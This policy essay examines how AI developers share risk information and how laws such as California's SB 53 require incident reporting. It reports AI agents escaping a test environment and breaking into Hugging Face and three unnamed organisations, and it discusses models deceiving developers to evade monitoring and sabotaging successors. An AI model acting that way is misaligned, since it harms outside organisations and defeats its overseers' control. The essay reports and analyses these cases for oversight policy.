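Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for bad behaviour, including flattery of the user, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially how they handled misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

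When developers test each other's models and publish the results, the public gets a check by someone other than the developer, which a private warning doesn't provide. A competitor also has the skill to find subtle problems and little reason to overlook them. Anthropic's finding that some of OpenAI's models did at least as well as its own is more credible because it wasn't in Anthropic's favor.

But the models were already on the market, so the tests couldn't have prevented a dangerous release. Participation was also voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. A company that expects to be tested in return might also test its partner less strictly. An independent body with comparable expertise and access would avoid that problem.

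### A common interest in stopping copycats

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models, according to the think tank FDD (2026). They are concerned about adversarial distillation, in which someone violates a developer's terms of service by sending its model huge numbers of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. If one company spots a suspicious pattern of accounts, the others can look for it on their own systems.

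In *The AI Security Landscape*, presented to a congressional subcommittee in June, Forum director Meserole (2026) made a safety argument for this exchange. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it.

The companies also have a strong commercial motive. US authorities estimate that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Each company that sends a warning therefore has reason to expect valuable ones back, and being copied is hardly embarrassing. The exchange shows that fierce competitors can cooperate when they benefit commercially, but it is weak evidence that they would be equally open about a dangerous failure of their own.

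### Why a company might keep quiet

A company may have no reason to send a warning even when it would save other companies far more than it would cost the sender. Suppose a developer finds a flaw, fixes it in its own models, and knows that the other five members of the Forum probably have the same flaw. A warning would save each of them $2 million, or $10 million in all, but it would cost the developer $3 million in expected damage to its reputation, legal risk and lost advantage. The group as a whole would gain $7 million, but the developer would lose $3 million, so it keeps quiet. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefit to the public, which would further strengthen the case for sharing.

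Reciprocity could change the calculation, if members expelled anyone who withheld information. But the other members would first have to find out, and nobody receives a warning that a company didn't send. The developer will share only if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the others discover its silence, V is the value of staying in the exchange, and c is the cost of sending the warning. If V is $4 million and c is $3 million, p has to be above 75%. If legal protection cuts c to $1 million, p only has to be above 25%. Protecting companies that share and catching those that don't therefore work best together.

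Some deterrents to sharing risk information are specific to AI. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied why companies and researchers might not tell the US government about a model's dangerous abilities. Companies worry that officials will leak their trade secrets. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information could conceivably be prosecuted for obtaining it. Checking some findings could be a crime, for example if the only way to confirm a model's recipe for an illegal drug is to make the drug. Employees and hired testers had often signed nondisclosure agreements.

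Most of these problems affect people who want to send a warning but fear the consequences. A legislature can do a lot to address that fear, but it has less influence over a company that doesn't want its rivals to know about a risk.

### What the law allows competitors to tell each other

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as fixing prices or limiting what they sell. Sharing jailbreaks carries little obvious antitrust risk. But if one company discovered a serious flaw in every leading model, the safest course might be for the developers of those models to delay their next releases until they had fixed it. Agreeing to do so would look rather like a deal between competitors to hold back their products.

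Legal uncertainty can discourage companies from sharing information even when the law would permit it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that companies hesitated to share test results partly because they didn't know whether antitrust law allowed it. The Forum has since built antitrust safeguards into its system, but in 2026 Meserole was still asking for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, especially on distillation. He also wanted the government to clarify when it might have to disclose what companies tell it in confidence.

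Cybersecurity companies have had clearer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government. The Act expired at the end of September 2025 (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Congress has since revived it for short periods, with gaps in between.

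The Act is due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. The House version of the annual defence bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version doesn't. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long extension without new limits on how officials deal with social media companies.

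The Act would cover only part of what AI developers need to share. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share information about attacks, told Roll Call that the Act's definitions could arguably cover many AI threats, but that Congress should add threats such as distillation attacks. A company that found its model could help someone make a virus more infectious would struggle to describe that as a cyber threat. Even with protection from lawsuits, sharing information could still harm a company's reputation or reduce its lead over competitors.

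### Lessons from cybersecurity

The recent lapses in the Act are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing since the long-term authority ended, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection. Still, it suggests that the law matters more for getting companies to start sharing than for keeping them sharing once they trust each other.

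If so, the lack of a similar law for AI is a bigger problem for newcomers than for the Forum's six members, who already have a working arrangement and can afford expensive lawyers.

Companies that share warnings also need someone to explain them and work out which are urgent. Otherwise, they can exchange many warnings and still be badly informed. Daniel reports that the federal cybersecurity agency now sends out fewer alerts, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds context to only some of the software flaws it catalogues. He blames cuts in funding and staff for both.

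There are few figures on how many attacks are prevented by sharing information about cyberattacks, so its success is unproven. Its main advantage may be that a company under attack can often tell others which internet addresses or files to block without revealing much about its own products. Information about a jailbreak is similar. But a finding that a model deceives its testers is harder to act on, because the recipient may need weeks of research to find out whether its own model does the same.

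### Lessons from aviation

Aviation is a better precedent for getting people to report their own mistakes. NASA has run a confidential, voluntary reporting system since 1976. Because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, a pilot can describe a near miss without sending the account directly to the regulator that could revoke her licence.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and repair stations, has had a voluntary scheme for their staff to report safety problems since 1997. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, the scheme deals with these problems by correcting them instead of punishing the person responsible. The FAA and the employer run it together, usually with a third party such as the employees' union.

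Confidentiality helps, but people still don't report everything. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports by European commercial pilots. Confidential reporting had positive effects, but how often pilots reported an incident depended on the type of error that caused it. Incidents caused by poor decisions offered especially little to learn from. If AI companies behave similarly, they might readily disclose a technical bug but say little about a manager who ignored a warning.

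People also stop reporting if nothing happens in response. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, argues that voluntary reporting systems in aviation depend on the belief that a report will produce a meaningful response. An exchange for AI risk information could support that belief by telling participants which warnings led to fixes.

It is harder to tell whether voluntary reports prevent crashes, because crashes are rare and aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved over the same decades. Historically, there has been little or no statistical evidence that an American airline's incidents predict its accidents. Sharing lessons from accidents has a clearer record, since it helped the industry recognise dangers such as metal fatigue. The number of reports is also hard to interpret as a measure of success, because a rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous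 or that pilots have become more willing to report problems. A count of the Forum's warnings would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

The Forum differs from these schemes in several ways:

| | US cybersecurity law | US aviation schemes | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who share | Limits on liability, until 11 December unless Congress acts | Correction instead of punishment | The members' own agreement |
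| Government's role | Exchanges warnings with companies | NASA or the FAA receives reports | None in the exchange so far |
| Who can share | Any company | Pilots and other staff | Six companies |
| Typical subject | Attacks by outsiders | Mistakes and hazards at work | Attacks by outsiders, and dangerous abilities of members' models |

The most important difference between aviation and AI may be who decides to share information. In aviation, a pilot or mechanic who notices a hazard can report it herself. Under the Forum's agreement, the companies exchange the information, so a worried engineer may have to persuade her employer first. A confidential channel for individual staff at AI companies would make it harder for a company to withhold information about a problem, which would raise p in the formula.

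Airlines around the world fly similar aircraft, so when one finds a fault, the others can often use the information. AI developers can benefit from sharing in the same way, because their models have some weaknesses in common. But airlines compete mainly on fares and routes, so an airline gives little away by reporting a faulty valve. An AI developer may give away more, because its most serious findings are often about the abilities it hopes to sell.

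### Who checks the members?

Companies have to keep the jailbreaks they exchange from the public, and they probably wouldn't be candid with each other without confidentiality. Outsiders therefore rely on a body that the companies fund to tell them how well the companies are doing. They can't see whether one member contributes most of the warnings, whether another receives warnings but contributes none, or whether all six know of a danger that none of them has fixed.

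An independent auditor could still scrutinize some of what happens in a closed exchange. The auditor could sample jailbreaks that outside researchers had reported to individual members, then check the records to see how many the members passed on, how quickly, and what the recipients did. The auditor could publish the totals and keep the jailbreaks secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends protections for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and both would help reveal information that a company had not shared.

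Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a safety standards body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The comparison offers little reassurance, because a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, while the planned body would have no such oversight.

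### An early-warning system

The people who most need a warning may work outside AI. If a new model can find flaws in the software that controls water supplies, the water companies have to repair that software, and they won't see a warning sent only to other AI developers.

O'Brien and colleagues designed a system for this. It has three roles:

1. Finders discover a dangerous ability. They could be developers, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers.
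2. A coordinator, preferably a US government office, receives the reports, judges how serious they are and passes them on.
3. Defenders act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies and others with relevant powers, such as firms that make DNA to order and could refuse a dangerous request.

In the main example, a developer discovers partway through training that a model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result while the developer tightens security around the model. The agency and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses across several industries. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

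O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or roughly $8,000 to $80,000 a report. That is cheap compared with the damage from one serious attack. But the estimate assumed that most reports would come from five to ten companies testing their models about once a quarter. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a coordinator would now probably face many more reports, including some from outsiders using AI to look for problems.

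The proposal has harder problems than cost. Experts told the researchers that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague, which could lead nervous companies to send the office too many trivial reports while others left out serious ones. Another problem is that some dangers don't clearly belong to any agency. A health agency could prepare for a biological threat, but no agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its developers, so the coordinator might have to deal with such cases itself.

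The choice of office would also matter. O'Brien and colleagues thought companies might be less nervous about reporting to the US AI Safety Institute, because it was part of NIST, which isn't a regulator. NASA has much the same advantage in aviation. They preferred to combine voluntary reports with compulsory ones from the largest developers, since the companies with the most worrying results might otherwise stay silent.

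Parts of this system exist in a looser form. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor. Anthropic and OpenAI also give selected security experts early access to powerful models so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. This goes further than a warning because the experts can use the models themselves.

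Meserole would strengthen these channels instead of creating new institutions, because people already trust them. But he also argued that the hacking abilities of the latest models followed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers' awareness of it had been fairly low. Early in 2025, for instance, researchers forecast that the best score on a test of software engineering would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and the leading models reached about 80%. Much of this information was public, but officials seem to have lacked someone whose job was to notice it, explain it and tell the right agency. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to do this.

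### The Paris Call

In November 2026 a group of governments and companies promised to build something similar across borders. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call, commits its signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and calls rapid alerts essential. The information would cover serious cyber incidents, failures to keep AI under control, and early signs of serious harm. It could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which the Forum's agreement doesn't offer.

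The declaration commits its signatories to much less than the headline suggests. They only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, and they set no deadline for deciding. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak, and on this point the text supports the complaint.

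The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that Canada's list had six countries and ten companies, and that others can still join. Mistral, which is outside the Forum, is on both lists, so the declaration could connect some developers that don't yet share warnings with each other. Only three of the Forum's six members, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, appear on either list. Google, Amazon and Meta are on neither, nor are the governments of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based.

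## Can the law make developers report risks as well as properties?

California has required the largest AI developers to report risks since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Developers covered by California's law must publish safety plans, tell the state about certain incidents, and summarise the dangers of models they use in-house. The law's main weaknesses are that officials mostly have to take a developer's word for what it reports, and that some alarming events don't meet the definition of an incident.

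### Where the idea came from

Kolt and colleagues argued for this kind of reporting in 2024. The public AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only tangible harm from models in use. If a developer discovered during testing that a model could help make a weapon, the database would not include that finding.

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have created new liability for harm caused by AI and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then commissioned the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report's "trust but verify" principles shaped SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as lighter and more flexible. Singer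 was a lead writer of the report that shaped SB 53, so his assessment is not independent.

The legislature also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Singer and Phillips-Robins add that an earlier version would have required outside audits.

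### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties fall on large developers:

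| Duty | Which developers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | The public |
| Basic facts about each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of each new model's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
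| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
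- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. SB 53 sets no standard for how a developer addresses these topics, but a large developer must follow whatever framework it publishes. It must also review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

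Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to 0.01% of its revenue for a violation in California, compared with up to 3% in the EU. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but not face a fine under it.

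### Does California ask for compute or parameter counts?

SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose either figure. The report on a new model must include its release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Training compute only determines whether the law applies, and the developer makes that calculation itself.

This makes the law harder to enforce. If a company releases a powerful model without a report, officials can't easily tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company ignored the law. A confidential compute figure, like the one the EU's AI Office can request, would help officials find out.

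The legislature seems to have anticipated part of this problem. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### What counts as an incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

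These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident, which is narrow. The following examples are invented:

| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's parameters, and nobody is hurt | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes $200 million of damage, but no injuries | Probably not, because the damage is below $1 billion |
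| During ordinary work, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Yes |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No |

Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that this definition set a considerably higher bar than earlier drafts did. The higher bar saves companies paperwork, but governments learn less from near misses. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the event didn't meet the reporting threshold.

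Writing a better definition is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report under it.

Information about even a reportable incident may not reach everyone who could use it. California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw, so those developers would have to learn of it through voluntary exchange. States may not share reports with each other either. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York could send confidential reports to other states through a secure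 platform that financial regulators already use.

### Protection for whistleblowers

If a developer decides not to report an incident, officials may only learn about it from a whistleblower. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law.

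Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and pass the concerns to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The protection is strong, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that their company broke the law, so "illusion" goes too far. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger may have little protection if no law has been broken.

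### New York, Illinois and the EU

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. The main exception is that Illinois requires large developers to have independent audits. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers similar topics.

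| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California | Similar to California | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Main safety document | Public framework | Safety framework | Safety framework | Model report for the regulator |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, every three months by default | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Similar to California | The model report describes how the developer uses the model, including to build or test other models |
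| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Required | Required | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Compulsory independent audit | The Commission can evaluate models itself |

The details about internal use in New York and the EU and about the EU's deadlines come from Charnock and colleagues. They point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose.

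The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thinks the state laws could become a national standard in practice if Congress does nothing. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed this route and calls it "reverse federalism". In August 2026 OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A large developer has a commercial reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but it would presumably not ask for stricter rules if the existing ones were a heavy burden.

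KPMG warns that the Trump administration may challenge some of the state laws. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but KPMG says it is unclear whether such provisions would reduce the risk of a challenge.

### What the first year has produced

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incident reports each year, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Until then, there are no official figures, so the public can't tell how many incident reports the state has received, if any.

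*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. During the law's first year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases, so previously hypothetical risks are now documented. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

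In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute examines all three state laws and also favours compulsory transparency. He considers it the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

It is harder to show that the laws have made developers more careful. SB 53's findings state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed. The laws should usefully make it harder for developers to abandon their commitments, but that is a smaller change than making them adopt new ones.

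A dispute over OpenAI is the best test so far. In May 2026 the company published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The group accuses OpenAI of at least three violations.

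OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says that policy doesn't assess loss of control.

No court has ruled on the accusation. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it would still have to show that its system cards summarised the results as the law requires. But the case shows an advantage of SB 53, because a small non-profit could compare a company's promises with its conduct using only public documents, which it couldn't have done with a parameter count.

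But the maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, which is trivial for OpenAI. The company could also have avoided the problem by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out that developers only have to follow rules they choose themselves.

### The missing check

No one routinely verifies what a developer reports under SB 53. A developer must say how much it involved outside evaluators, but can comply by saying it involved none. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but would first have to learn that it was false.

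Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum standard but opposes copying SB 53 into federal law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) argues that California can fix an outdated law fairly easily because its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree. A federal version would therefore need to give an agency the power to change which models, safety measures and incidents the law covers.

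The framework that ARI (2026) published in August would add the regular checks that SB 53 lacks. The government would set binding standards on a fixed cycle, do most of the checking itself, and accredit private verifiers. Developers could choose some of these verifiers but would also undergo audits that the government assigned. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each type of risk. Assigning auditors would reduce a conflict of interest, since an auditor that depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient.

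Defenders of SB 53 reply that it was meant as a first step. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that experts don't yet agree on standards for dangerous behaviour, so the law should first produce the information lawmakers need to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that acting too early could lock in bad policies, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks.

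This is a good reason to start with reporting, but not to leave out verification. Lawmakers can't learn much from reports that may be incomplete, and a narrow definition of an incident excludes many of the near misses they would learn the most from. The argument has also weakened somewhat since SB 53 passed, because the incidents that reporting was meant to help lawmakers anticipate have begun to happen.

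### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed answer for models that developers use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data, or maintaining the company's core systems. They include models that are also sold to the public, because these can be just as dangerous as internal-only models when a developer gives them access to the company's training systems.

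They would give priority to four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards does the developer use?
4. What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The answer to the last question is a simple figure that can bear directly on risk. Suppose a developer reports that experts review 95% of the changes, and a year later reports 40%. An official would learn that models were making many more changes unsupervised, which would give a misaligned model a better chance of sabotaging its successor.

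The full list also covers how long the models work without human direction, how many employees can use them, what uses the company forbids, and whether it has tried to get a model past its own monitors. One figure on the list, the share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to internal models, is close to a model property. A rising share suggests that the developer is automating more of its research. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving sensitive versions of this figure only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because rivals who saw a sudden rise might speed up their own work.

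Under the proposal, developers would report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but an important change could occur just after a report. If little had changed, the developer could mostly confirm its previous report. SB 53 also sets three months as the default, but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule.

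ARI's plan goes further on AI that helps build AI. Each large developer would file a confidential quarterly report on the automation of its own research, and another after any material change. The government could then update its standards before they fell too far behind the models.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement about an internal model is risky for the developer only if an outsider eventually learns the truth.

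Some developers have given outside evaluators better access, though. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the evaluator METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk. In another exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities that Anthropic couldn't have included in a written report because it didn't know about them.

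### Who would do the checking

California has begun to build a system of AI auditors through two laws, but neither requires developers to have an audit, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 creates state-approved organisations that can assess models, and the state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving them. A developer that has an audit under SB 813 can cite it in its defence if someone later sues over harm. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, which starts in 2029.

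California may soon go further. In November its Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would still have to act on these recommendations.

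The main proposals in Congress have also moved towards outside checks. Under an early House draft, the Great American AI Act, licensed organisations would have audited large developers twice a year, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The legal research group LawAI says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have run the system with $100 million a year.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan then turned the core of that draft, including the audits, into the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the bill, developers would report incidents to the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to an analysis published by FAI. Trahan has since revised the bill.

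Two newer proposals would give the government a more direct role, according to Transformer's December comparison of the bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators who work there every day could notice problems that the developer left out of its reports and that an auditor visiting twice a year might miss.

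The White House has so far relied on voluntary promises. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the administration's agreement with leading AI companies as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Under the accord, signed with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

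These auditors could start work years before any that Congress requires. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, and a voluntary agreement gives the public no right to see what the auditor found.

### When reporting discourages looking

Developers can only report the dangers they know about, so a reporting rule may give them a reason not to look for others. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about public disclosure, which could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

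Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run an optional safety test. It will do so only if

p × (b − d) > t

where p is the chance that the test finds a problem, b is what the company gains by finding it early, d is what it loses by having to report it, and t is the cost of the test. If p is 20%, b is $10 million and t is $1 million, the test is worth $2 million to a company that can keep the result to itself, so the company runs it. If reporting a problem would cost the company $6 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the test is worth only $800,000, and the company skips it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a disclosure rule could leave both the developer and the government knowing less.

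SB 53 avoids the worst version of this problem. It fines developers for hiding an incident, making a false statement or breaking their own framework, but not for having an incident. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are also exempt from public-records requests, which lowers d. But a large developer has to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report.

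If the law required specific tests, developers could no longer choose to skip them, though they could still run them half-heartedly. Outside evaluators would help more, because they could look for dangers that the company would prefer not to find. Both measures would require the kind of standards and access that California's November recommendations call for.

Definitions create a similar temptation. The developer usually decides first whether an event qualifies as an incident, and its lawyers can often find a reason why it doesn't. For example, a model's deception counts under SB 53 only if it "materially" increases catastrophic risk, and a company could sincerely disagree with the state about whether it does. Heavier fines for late reports would make some companies more forthcoming, but others might read the definition more narrowly.

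Lawmakers could instead require confidential reports of a much wider range of events, including near misses, and promise not to use a prompt and honest report against the company that files it. Heavy fines would apply only to concealment. The Office of Emergency Services would receive many more reports and would need staff who could tell a minor bug from an early sign that a model was escaping control.

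## What did the AI security incidents of summer 2026 show about both tools?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found break-ins it had missed for up to three months. Publishing parameter counts, compute figures or data summaries would almost certainly not have warned anyone.

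OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, which the company hasn't named.

### Who learned what, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the breach. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

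The internal dates in the table come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). "No known duty" means no law clearly required the step.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Channel | Voluntary or required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using internet access it shouldn't have | Internal | No known duty to tell outsiders |
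| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff open an incident but miss its wider meaning | Internal | No known duty to tell outsiders |
| 16 July | The public learns of the Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face's website | Voluntary, though the law may require notices to people whose data leaked |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Internal investigation | No known duty to investigate |
| By 21 July | Hugging Face learns who was responsible | Direct contact | No known duty |
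| By 21 July | The European Commission learns of OpenAI's role | Private notice | Disputed |
| 21 July | The public and other developers learn of OpenAI's role | OpenAI's website | Voluntary |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic finds its own three incidents | Search of its test records | Voluntary |
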